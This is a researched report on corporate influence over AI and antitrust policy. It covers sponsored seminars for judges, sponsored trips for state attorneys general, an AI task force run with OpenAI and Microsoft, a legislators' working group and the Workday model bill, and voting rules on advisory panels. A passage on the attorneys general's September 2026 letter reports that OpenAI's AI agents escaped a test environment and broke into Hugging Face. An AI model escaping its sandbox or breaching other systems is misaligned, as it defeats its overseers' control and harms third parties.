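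The *Times* described a week-long trip to Huntington Beach, California, in 2019, which the institute organised and mostly paid for. According to extracts in *A captive academic mouthpiece for Big Tech* (Bruce, 2020), the guests were antitrust officials from Australia, Brazil, China, Japan and eight other countries, and dinner included steak at $110 a plate. The teachers included a senior federal judge and a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. In the text republished by RegTech Africa, critics and people who had attended similar events told the *Times* that the classes had a clear message that competition does best when governments do not intervene.

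American judges also attend the institute's seminars. The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) used public records to count nearly 60 who had attended in places such as Hawaii, Florence and the Napa Valley. Many of these judges now oversee major antitrust cases.

The institute describes its work as education. Its page for a 2022 course in Europe, *GAI Economics Institute for Competition Law Judges*, advertises an "in-depth study" of antitrust issues and an "analytical toolkit" for people with no background in the subject. The page puts the number of judges trained at more than 250 and lists former heads of both federal antitrust agencies among the faculty. The agenda for a week-long seminar in Maui that summer, which a judge had to disclose, fits that description. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of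 West Virginia's *Privately Funded Seminar Disclosure Report* (2022) lists sessions on demand and supply, monopoly and innovation, and competitive effects in digital markets. The speakers included Joshua Wright, who worked on the 2011 study on appeals, and three colleagues from his law school.

Lectures with titles like these could argue for or against breaking up a technology company. An outsider would learn more from knowing whether anyone on the programme favoured tougher enforcement and had time to argue for it. The Manne results make it plausible that such a week affects later decisions, but they can't be applied directly to these officials, because Manne took judges in the order they applied, while officials who accept a trip to Huntington Beach may be the ones who already liked the message.

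One reason regulators accept sponsored trips is a shortage of money. PYMNTS reported that the European Commission's competition department set aside €560,000 for staff travel in 2022, down from more than €880,000 in 2019, and that outside parties could pay for some lower-priority trips. Updated rules no longer allow companies to pay for Commission staff to travel, according to a summary by the European Ombudsman.

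### What sponsors of the Attorney General Alliance bought

Every American state has an attorney general, its chief government lawyer, and voters elect 43 of the 50. Attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, and in some states they now also enforce AI law. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the state's safety law for advanced models, as Moore (2026) explains in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

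The Attorney General Alliance grew out of a western regional group in 2019. By 2022 it had members from 45 states, according to Axios' *State AGs' corporate cash cow*. States pay dues, about $10,000 a year in Alaska's case, but companies pay far more. CNN's *Corporate interests pay for luxury foreign trips* (2025) found from the group's financial documents that sponsorship came to nearly $27 million between 2019 and 2023. Because of this funding, the alliance's meetings count as industry-convened, even though attorneys general chair it.

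Journalists have obtained internal reports and brochures that list the prices. The Associated Press obtained one for a story that ABC News ran as *About half of US state AGs went on France trip* (2024).

| Year | Payment | Benefits included | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50,000 | Access to invitation-only events | Axios |
| 2023 | $20,000 | Three seats at events during the year | ABC News |
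| 2023 | $100,000 | Invitation-only events and speaking slots closed to $30,000 donors | CNN |
| 2023 | $150,000 | Thirty seats at events during the year | ABC News |

A seat cost about $6,700 at the lower sponsorship price and $5,000 at the higher one, so a company paid less per seat if it sent several lobbyists. Amazon and Pfizer each gave at least $500,000 in 2021. Depending on their tier, sponsors could also suggest speakers, panellists, working groups and white papers. These suggestions can affect what the meeting discusses, whereas a seat only provides contact, and readers of the final programme cannot tell which items sponsors suggested.

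In November 2023 the alliance took about a dozen attorneys general from both parties to South Africa. CNN obtained a guest list that also included lawyers, lobbyists or executives from Uber, TikTok, Amazon and Pfizer. The programme covered cybersecurity and environmental law, and the trip included a safari, a wine tour and a stay at a five-star hotel. "So just keep internal," an alliance employee wrote about the list of invitees. Two months earlier, 17 states and the Federal Trade Commission had sued Amazon, alleging that it kept a monopoly by unfair means. Text messages suggest that several attorneys general whose states had joined that lawsuit accepted invitations to the trip, which a senior member of Amazon's policy team was also due to attend.

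The following summer, 26 attorneys general, about half the country's, signed up for a trip to Normandy. The alliance offered each a $15,000 flight allowance. The schedule had four hours of business meetings and more than two days of ceremonies and sightseeing, according to KTOO's *Alaska's attorney general flew to South Africa and France* (2025). Treg Taylor of Alaska, who later chaired the alliance, went with his wife, and the alliance spent at least $20,000 on their trip. The state's published travel report listed a $650 conference in Colorado but not the France trip, which Taylor disclosed in a filing that the state releases only on request.

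Chris Toth criticized the alliance in 2022, in the letter announcing his retirement as head of the older National Association of Attorneys General. He called the alliance "overwhelmingly dependent on corporate and lobbyist money" and said that donors "essentially buy programming". When an attorney general accepts a flight, he wrote, part of the fare comes from someone that official is investigating or suing. Toth was writing about a rival organization and didn't name any companies or investigations. His association's president, Tom Miller of Iowa, said that Toth spoke only for himself, and two years later the association co-sponsored the trip to France. But Toth's claim about dependence is consistent with the alliance's accounts. Sponsors supplied more than half of its income in the year to June 2020 and nearly two-thirds the year before, while Toth's association got most of its income from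 dues and a share of legal settlements.

Phil Weiser of Colorado, who chaired the alliance when the letter came out, rejected all of it. He told Axios, in *Group led by Colorado attorney general criticized for potential conflicts*, that he took no part in fundraising, that attorneys general decide the substance of the conferences, and that "Anyone who wants access to me can have access to me." Two donors, Comcast and TurboTax, had recently settled disputes with his office, and he did not recall discussing pending cases with sponsors. Even if his account is true, sponsors have the right to make suggestions, so attorneys general might approve every session but still choose largely from companies' ideas.

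Weiser's point about access is weaker. A consumer group could presumably get an appointment with him, but an appointment is not the same as several days of shared meals. Brian Frosh, formerly Maryland's attorney general, remembered sitting beside one lobbyist at alliance dinners, then moving to another table to sit beside the next. Tom Jones, whose conservative American Accountability Foundation obtained many of the records, told KTOO that "the other side of that conversation" is missing on the foreign trips because advocates of tougher enforcement can't afford the fees. Jones has his own quarrel with the alliance, which his group accuses of helping companies push liberal policies. The alliance's deputy director says that academics and non-profits attend free but would not name any that had, according to CBS News Colorado's *Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser attends lavish event in Hawaii*.

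Keith Ellison of Minnesota, who went to South Africa, defended the travel. He said he knew how reporters use such trips to embarrass politicians, but that "there is real work that we are doing" for constituents in a globalised world. The office of Delaware's Kathy Jennings told CoastTV that her trips had been critical for planning legal strategy with other states. That benefit is real, but it comes from attorneys general meeting one another, which they could do without a sponsor. Taylor's defence does depend on the companies. He said that knowing their people helps him to settle problems without "long, nasty and expensive" litigation. A guest list doesn't show whether an early settlement saves the public money or lets a company off cheaply.

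The best evidence against undue influence is that states keep suing sponsors. States sued Amazon while it was among the alliance's biggest donors. Years earlier, when the alliance's western predecessor met on Maui, Hawaii's attorney general told HuffPost that his office had pursued online travel companies for back taxes even though they came to the meetings. The records CNN reviewed do not show whether anyone discussed an active case on the trips. Colin Provost, who studies state attorneys general at University College London, told the Associated Press that the optics are often bad but a corrupting influence is hard to prove.

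### An AI task force, followed by lawsuits

On 13 November 2025, Attorneys General Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced an AI Task Force in partnership with developers including OpenAI and Microsoft. The Attorney General Alliance helps run it. According to the Utah Attorney General's Office, the task force is meant to identify emerging problems with AI, develop "basic safeguards" that developers should follow, especially to protect children, and maintain a standing forum in which attorneys general can respond together to new developments. Jackson said they could not wait for Congress, which had not passed basic protections.

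The safeguards are voluntary, and the announcement sets no deadline for writing them and no penalty for ignoring them. They could still matter in court, because a company that publicly promises to follow a safeguard and then doesn't may be deceiving consumers, which attorneys general can already punish. OpenAI and Microsoft would then have helped write a standard that officials later apply to them. The task force promises to work with "experts, and stakeholders", but apart from the alliance, the announcement names only the two companies as outside partners. Once the task force publishes its list of problems, comparing it with the complaints that attorneys general were already making would show whether it leaves out any that would be costly for developers.

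Jackson and Brown did not always side with the industry. Both had joined a successful effort to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a federal budget bill. In the month they launched the task force, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing another attempt to block such laws, as Weaver, Cease and Kromm record in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*.

Over the next year, attorneys general repeatedly acted against AI companies, and Moore lists many of these actions. In December 2025, a group led by Pennsylvania and New Jersey demanded stronger safeguards from chatbot makers. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI over harm to children, the first state suit against a chatbot company, and California opened an investigation into sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a coalition led by New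 York subpoenaed the company's documents. Campaign money, a separate channel from sponsorship, did not prevent these actions either. OpenAI had given $125,000 to the campaign group for Democratic attorneys general three months before New York's Democratic attorney general led the subpoena.

On 14 October 2026, eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) emphasizes young users. If the alliance still has 45 member states, at least three of the eight belong to it.

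Some attorneys general who had accepted the alliance's hospitality also called for binding rules. Kwame Raoul of Illinois replied "Count me in!" to an all-expenses-paid trip to Spain in 2022, and Ellison went to South Africa. In September 2026 both joined a group of 26 attorneys general who asked Congress to regulate AI immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and safety decisions made by people without a profit motive (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). Their main example was an attack that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another signatory, Dan Rayfield of Oregon, said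 companies should not be left to police themselves (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

This record is hard to reconcile with simple capture, in which officials go easy on a company that sponsors them. The letter to Congress is also evidence against a narrowed agenda, because it goes well beyond the child-safety problems that the task force had stressed. Still, most attorneys general face voters, and suing an AI company over harm to children is popular, so a sponsor's influence would be least likely to show in lawsuits of this kind. It could show in cases that nobody brings, or in the terms that end the current ones. If a settlement with OpenAI adopted safeguards that OpenAI had helped the task force write, the company's influence would be visible in the text.

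A comparison like the one Ash and colleagues made for judges would be better evidence than a list of lawsuits. Attorneys general decide publicly whether to join each multistate case, and travel records give the dates of many trips, so a researcher could check whether attorneys general become less likely to join cases against a sponsor after travelling with its staff. The main obstacle is that they choose their trips and are not admitted in order of application, so those who go may already have been friendlier to business.

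### Company money at a research conference

Companies also sponsor conferences attended mostly by researchers. These events matter to regulation indirectly, because officials take many of their categories and tests from published research. One of the best known is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, runs for people who study the social effects of AI.

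In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued that company influence at the conference deserves the same suspicion as in medicine and public health, where researchers have long recognised a conflict of interest when a firm pays for the evaluation of its own product. Their main concern was "silences" in the research record, meaning work that is missing because industry and universities are so entangled. Their concept of "corporate capture" is broader than regulatory capture, since it can happen without any official changing a policy.

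Such gaps in research can arise without censorship. A researcher who hopes to get data or a job from a company has a reason to choose a question the company will accept. Suppose that many researchers therefore study how to make a hiring system treat men and women alike, and few study whether employers should use such systems at all. Officials who read the literature will find good tests for the first problem and little on the second, even though every paper they read may be sound.

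FAccT has not excluded its critics or banned criticism of companies. It published the paper by Young and colleagues, and the 2025 programme on its website included a session on mapping corporate power in military AI spending. *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (boyd, 2026) describes a paper on the political economy of AI that boyd's co-author, Janet Vertesi, presented at FAccT in June 2026. That paper treats AI as a project that sustains networks of wealth and power. These examples are weaker evidence about the questions that nobody submits, because a conference programme cannot list them. Medical researchers can compare company-funded trials of a drug with independent trials of the same drug. In AI ethics, the nearest equivalent would be to compare which harms company-funded and independent teams chose to test for when auditing the same system.

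## A working group of US state legislators and the bills that followed

Between 2023 and 2025, more than 200 American state legislators joined an AI working group convened by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank that gets most of its money from private sources. Several of the group's leaders sponsored closely related bills, one of which became the first broad state law on AI. A reporter obtained a confidential draft bill from a software company that had pitched its ideas to the group, so outsiders can compare some of the texts.

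### Who ran the group and who paid

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, had earlier worked with legislators elsewhere to spread a common model for data privacy laws. In May 2023 he announced plans for a similar effort on AI, and more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney said technology companies had told lawmakers "loud and clear" that they disliked a patchwork of state laws. He wanted states to agree on concepts and definitions early and then adapt them locally. The group therefore began with an industry complaint, though legislators have their own reasons to avoid 50 incompatible laws.

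By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, as it was then called, had members from more than 45 states. Future of Privacy Forum (2024) described it as led by lawmakers. Maroney chaired a steering committee that chose the topics and consisted of ten legislators from both parties and one official from California's privacy agency. Some sessions were open to outside experts, and others only to lawmakers and their staff.

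FPF had a smaller but not trivial part in setting the agenda. It helped the committee find speakers, and experts who wanted to present sent their work to FPF, which passed it on "as appropriate". Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, a Q&A page, says that FPF's member companies had no contact with the group unless the committee invited one of their experts to speak. Every session ran under the Chatham House Rule. No public list shows which speakers FPF suggested or turned away, so outsiders cannot tell how much the committee relied on its advice.

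FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote that he was proud that over 90 per cent of its funding came from the private sector. That includes both companies and foundations, and he did not say how much came from each. Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that nearly all the biggest technology companies fund FPF, as do OpenAI and Anthropic. If companies supply most of the private money, the working group was industry-convened even though legislators chaired it. Polonetsky said FPF had neither sought nor received grants for this work, which suggests that FPF paid for it from its general budget. A company that contributes to a general budget has less say over a single project than a sponsor of the Attorney General Alliance, who could buy a speaking slot.

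### Four committee members and their bills

Four members of the steering committee sponsored the bills that drew the most attention.

| Sponsor | Bill | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| James Maroney (Democrat, Connecticut) | SB 2 (2024) | Passed the Senate but died in the House after the governor threatened a veto |
| Robert Rodriguez (Democrat, Colorado) | SB 205 (2024) | Became law in May 2024, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026 |
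| Michelle Maldonado (Democrat, Virginia) | HB 2094 (2025) | Passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it |
| Giovanni Capriglione (Republican, Texas) | HB 1709 (2025) | The sponsor introduced a much narrower version in March 2025 |

All four bills applied mainly to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide whether someone gets a job, a loan, a place at school or something similarly important. Companies that built such systems had to give information to the companies that used them. The companies using them then had to write an impact assessment explaining what the system was for, what could go wrong and how they would prevent discrimination. The bills included exemptions that depended on human review, and they limited private lawsuits. In Colorado, for instance, only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected job applicant could not sue under it.

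The link between the Connecticut and Colorado bills is well established. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that Rodriguez told a hearing in April 2024 that he was working with Maroney. The Colorado business news site The Sum & Substance reported that Rodriguez usually changed his bill when Maroney changed the Connecticut one. *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024), from the research and advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also found that the two bills closely matched.

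The two men may not have needed the working group to do this. Pluribus News reported that they had got to know each other through earlier work on data privacy, so they might have written matching bills anyway. The group probably mattered more for the states that followed. Ball counted ten states considering laws similar to Colorado's in early 2025, and he says that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill of this kind. This suggests that the group helped spread the bill, but Colorado's law was public by then, and any legislator could have copied it without attending a meeting.

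Members also did not all copy the same text. Christine Chandler of New Mexico signed the group's open letter in December 2024, then sponsored a bill that Consumer Reports endorsed. According to Pluribus News' *AI regulation advocates steer around more potholes* (2025), a Consumer Reports analyst said at least four states were considering rules "considerably stronger" than Colorado's. The group may have narrowed what some members were willing to propose, but it did not do so for all of them.

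### The model bill from Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants, so it had a large stake in how states defined an automated decision. *Workday’s Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (Laufer, 2024), a set of slides for state legislators, says that nearly one in four American job applications passes through the company's platform. Workday was also defending against a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says its software led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. Workday says the suit has no merit.

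In March 2024 a reporter revealed that Workday had written a model bill, a draft law for legislators to copy, and shared it with lawmakers in several states. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found closely similar language in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Key passages of Maroney's Connecticut bill matched the model almost word for word. He told The Record that Workday executives had sent him the draft and that he had considered their ideas. This is unusually good evidence of influence because it includes the company's text, the legislator's own account of receiving it and a bill with matching language.

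A Workday executive also addressed the working group, but that presentation cannot explain the wording because it took place on 1 March 2024, more than three weeks after the Connecticut bill appeared. On the available evidence, Maroney got the clause from the company, which sent it to him as any lobbyist might have done.

Critics worried most about the passage that determines which systems the law covers. The table below shows it between the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of an earlier California bill and Colorado's statute, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

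| Text | Systems it covers |
|---|---|
| California's AB 331 (proposed in 2023) | Those intended for "making, or being a controlling factor in making" consequential decisions |
| Workday's model bill | Those "specifically developed and marketed", or "specifically modified", to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision |
| Colorado's SB 205 (enacted in 2024) | Those that make, or are "a substantial factor in making", a consequential decision |

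Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top 20 and hires one. Under Workday's wording, the employer could say that the recruiter's judgement controlled the decision, and the law would not apply. Colorado's wording makes that argument much harder, because the ranking plainly affected who had a chance. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told The Record that the Workday clause "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses AI and remains accountable. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but the employer would decide which kind of decision it had made, and the model bill required no independent audit to check.

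The Colorado law shared much of the Connecticut bill's structure but not Workday's most contested threshold. A critic who claims that Workday influenced the law through Maroney would have to show which of Workday's other passages ended up in it.

### What a text comparison can show

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, searched for copies of the model bill on a larger scale. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They split the model bill into sentences, dropped any with fewer than ten words and compared the rest with each bill. Their software counted how many characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one passage into the other. At the cut-off score of 80 per cent, about one character in five can differ. The researchers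 called a bill "highly similar" if at least ten sentences from the model reached that score.

Nine bills met the similarity threshold, three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025. Three came from Illinois, two from California, and one each from New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington. None came from Colorado, Virginia or Texas, and Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold. The Communications Workers of America (CWA, 2026), a trade union, counts more states. It refers to "Workday Bills" in at least 11, including Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia, and cites a 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy & Technology. The union does not explain how similar a bill had to be to count.

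The ACLU's result for Connecticut does not prove The Record wrong. Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill, while The Record looked at a draft that Maroney said he was still refining. Pham and colleagues also cut bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI terms. Their test is good at finding wholesale copying, but because it requires ten matching sentences, it will miss a bill that copies a single clause, even if that clause determines who has to obey the law.

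Similarity also does not show who copied whom, and ideas may have passed in both directions between Workday and legislators. Pham and colleagues say they do not know whether or when Workday gave its draft to particular legislators, and that some of the 2023 bills may have influenced the draft. California's use of "controlling factor" in 2023 makes that influence plausible. That October, a Workday lobbyist, Chandler Morse, was urging Maryland legislators to follow the lead of the California sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. When she introduced a new version in February 2024, Morse said Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

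Civil rights groups also write model bills, and a template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law matched 12 bills in the same study, more than Workday's did. It is normal for legislators with few staff to copy outside drafts, as Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labour would predict. Unlike the civil rights groups, Workday had a product that the bill would regulate.

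### Too weak for consumer groups, too strict for free-market ones

Consumer and labour groups said the bills left people unprotected, while free-market critics said they would stifle American AI with paperwork. *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, a news story reposted by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes both complaints. It reports that all the bills waived requirements where there was "sufficient human review". Consumer groups feared that an employee simply approving whatever the software recommended would count as sufficient.

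Ball complained that the bills imported European law. He printed passages from the EU's AI Act beside Virginia's bill, and the resemblance is strong. For instance, both exempt a system that performs a "narrow procedural task", and both require an assessment of how a company uses a high-risk system. Ball said that part of FPF's role was to export European technology regulation to American states. He cited research estimating that complying with the AI Act would likely cost a company 5 to 15 per cent of its spending on AI, and argued that the evidence of discrimination did not justify a burden of that size.

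The two sides were partly complaining about the same text. The EU law exempts some systems that look for patterns in past human decisions, so long as they are not meant to replace or influence the human assessment "without proper human review". The American phrase "sufficient human review" seems to derive from this wording. If so, at least one loophole that consumer groups blamed on industry came from the same EU law that Ball considered too strict, though this does not establish who first wanted the exception there.

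Ball said he was not claiming that FPF's funders supported the bills. Some of them probably did not. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, asked Virginia's governor to veto that state's bill. If Ball is right about who funds FPF, some companies funded both the forum that helped legislators agree on such bills and the campaign against one of them. Workday, however, endorsed the working group's efforts, so industry had no single position for the group to pass on.

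Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took the criticism further in April 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), which he chairs, he linked the bills to FPF's support for the Biden administration's AI policies and asked whether federal grants had influenced its work with the states. He demanded lists of meetings and participants and said that FPF had refused to name members outside the steering committee. Those records would answer many open questions about the group. Cruz inferred FPF's influence from its public statements and the subjects of the bills, and he cited no draft or message in which FPF told a legislator what to write.

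### How FPF answered

Polonetsky had already replied to similar charges in February. He wrote that lawmakers drove the agenda, that FPF was a neutral facilitator and that the federal grants did not pay for the group. He said that FPF did not work to import European rules and that it agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not suit the United States. He also denied that FPF had "any role" in the Texas bill. Capriglione had written it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had taken advice at local hearings.

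FPF's denial is credible on the question of drafting, and nobody has published evidence against it. But the Texas bill came before the working group while FPF was running it. In January 2025 the group asked EPIC to discuss the Texas and Connecticut bills, according to EPIC (2025). The Consumer Federation of America, another advocacy group, commented on both bills and on a "multi-state framework" for other lawmakers to use, according to *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*. FPF may have meant only that it wrote none of the bill, which would be consistent with hosting a discussion of it.

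"Neutral facilitator" is harder to accept as a full description of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). In a report on state AI bills, FPF says it "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" in addition to helping convene the group. Ball notes that FPF staff wrote broadly supportive articles about the bills and that legislators publicly thanked them. Maroney also sits on the leadership council of FPF's AI centre, according to Lawfare. This shows that FPF's staff knew the bills well, had views on them, and had a relationship with the main sponsor that went beyond booking speakers, though it doesn't prove that FPF wanted a particular clause.

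FPF also said on its question-and-answer page that the group did not aim to advance specific policies, though individual members might release model bills. By December 2024 the group was helping to produce legislation, even if it never voted on any. In an open letter that month, which IAPP published with 62 signatures from 32 states, the signatories said they were working together on legislation for 2025 and planned to publish draft models by early January. They added that no member would be endorsing another's draft.

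The sessions with EPIC and the Consumer Federation are the best sign that the group was not just a channel for industry. Both organisations asked for fewer exemptions and for a right to sue, which Workday's model did not include. However, Workday's draft reached Maroney while he was preparing his 2024 bill, and EPIC presented almost a year later, when Colorado had already passed its law. Consumer advocates may have spoken at earlier sessions, but the group published no list of speakers.

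Under Carpenter's standard of proof, this evidence establishes that Workday influenced one draft in Connecticut, but it does not prove capture. FPF's influence, even on the bills' wording, is an inference from who attended and how similar the bills were. Dated drafts and the speakers' names could confirm or refute it.

### A university takes over, and Colorado starts again

On 25 February 2025 FPF withdrew, saying that misperceptions about the group might damage FPF's non-partisan reputation. The following month Capriglione cut back his bill, and Virginia's governor vetoed Maldonado's. FPF's withdrawal is unlikely to have caused either. The new administration in Washington had turned against AI regulation, and business groups were already lobbying hard in both states.

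That September, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a State AI Policy Forum for legislators and their staff. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, says it will give them evidence about what AI systems do and focus on "knowledge building rather than outcomes". Pluribus News, in *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges*, called it a new group that offered legislators a fresh start, so it is FPF's successor in function only. Its format resembles that of FPF's group. Legislators on a steering committee help choose topics, guests come by invitation and the Chatham House Rule applies. Princeton has added an advisory council of academics. Replacing an industry-funded host also removes one reason for suspicion.

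Colorado's law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it "with reservations" and asked for changes. A state task force reported in January 2025 that business and consumer representatives agreed only on minor changes and were still divided over the meaning of "substantial factor" and how much care companies should have to take to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, and Polis appointed a new working group of technology companies and consumer advocates. Then Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

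Rodriguez introduced a replacement, SB 189, four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the compulsory risk-management programmes and the annual impact assessments (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Companies must instead tell people about automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Tatiana Rice, who had worked with the legislators' group for FPF, judged that this raised the threshold for coverage (Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, presentation, 2026).

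The new law only partly favors companies that sell AI systems. It voids any contract clause that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto someone else, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Rice and Zweifel-Keegan add that it divides liability under existing discrimination law between those who build a system and those who use it. The Sum & Substance reported that both consumer and business groups praised the bill (*Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups*, 2026). Some consumer advocates may have preferred a narrower law that would take effect to a broader one that a court had blocked.

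Rodriguez said in Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) that the new bill struck "an appropriate balance". But News From The States reported that he also told a Senate committee the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent to influence AI policy. If the industry had got what it wanted through FPF's group in 2024, it would have had little reason to spend so much on undoing the result. More likely, the group helped legislators agree on a law that some large companies could accept but many other businesses could not.

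Axios reported that SB 189 reflected many of the recommendations of Polis's working group. That group had a public convenor and included both sides, but it produced a much weaker law than the legislators' group had. Its members were negotiating under pressure from a hostile federal government and an approaching deadline, so the difference is weak evidence of which kind of forum serves the public better. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October 2026 and that enforcement was still suspended that month.

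## Advisory panels and standards committees with company chairs or members

Governor Polis's working group in Colorado was one of many panels governments have set up to advise them on AI. Companies often hold seats on these panels and sometimes chair them. A seat can give a company more influence than a conference invitation, because the panel writes a document that the government requested and may turn into law or official guidance. A member's influence over the document depends on the panel's rules and who applies them.

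### How a chair and a voting rule turn seats into text

The chair usually sets the agenda, chooses who writes the first draft and announces when the group has agreed. The first draft matters because busy members comment on the existing text and rarely add missing sections.

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power comes from deciding what a group votes on. Suppose a panel has to choose how strict a set of guidelines should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no guidelines and is the result if the panel fails to agree. The member in the middle of the group wants 4. If anyone can propose amendments and the majority decides, the panel will end up at 4, because any other number would lose to it. But if the chair alone decides what to put to a single vote, the middle member will accept anything between 0 and 8, because all of those numbers are closer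 to 4 than 0 is. A chair who wants 1 or 7 can therefore get it.

A consensus rule shifts much of this power to the member who wants the weakest guidelines. On a scale of strictness where 0 means no guidelines, a member who prefers 1 will block anything above 2, whatever the others want, because that member would rather have no guidelines. Consensus produces weak texts here only because there is no text if the panel fails to agree. If a strict rule applied by default, the same member would have to bargain for every concession.

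Few panels require unanimity. International standards bodies define consensus as the absence of "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair usually judges whether an objection is sustained and whether the objector is important. A member can also threaten to resign, which works if the convenor needs that member's name on the document.

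Who has time to attend a panel's meetings matters more than its quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present. A large company can pay someone to go to every meeting, while a charity may have one person following several panels. On a panel with 26 industry members out of 52, a quorum of half would let the industry members hold a valid meeting alone. In a more realistic case, all of them attend and only half of the others do, so industry members make up two-thirds of those present.

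| | EU expert group, 2018–19 | US security commission, 2018–21 | EU code of practice, 2024–25 | EU standards committee, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | European Commission | Two cabinet secretaries and senior members of six congressional committees | The EU's AI Office | National standards bodies |
| Industry share | 26 of 52 | About 6 of 15 | A minority of participants, but with separate workshops | Just over half |
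| Who held the pen | Members | Members and staff | 13 independent experts | Experts in working groups |
| Main change between drafts | "Red lines" became "concerns" | The final report added privacy safeguards | Discrimination became an optional risk | Drafting still under way in late 2025 |
| What government adopted | Voluntary guidelines | Parts of several laws | The whole code, as a voluntary route to compliance | None of the main standards by late 2025 |

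### The European expert group and its missing red lines

The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then to recommend policies. Its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia and sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. Of the 52 members, 23 worked for companies and three more for industry associations, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*. The group had only four specialists in ethics.

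Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the phrase "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave the same account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, as a leading opponent of the phrase. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

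Three weeks before publication, in slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". The final version, published in April 2019, refers to "concerns" and "tensions" that companies should weigh and document. Replacing a red line with a concern changes the meaning, because a company can then weigh the use against other considerations instead of being barred from it. Two members from very different parts of the group, an academic and a consumer advocate, agree on who wanted the change.

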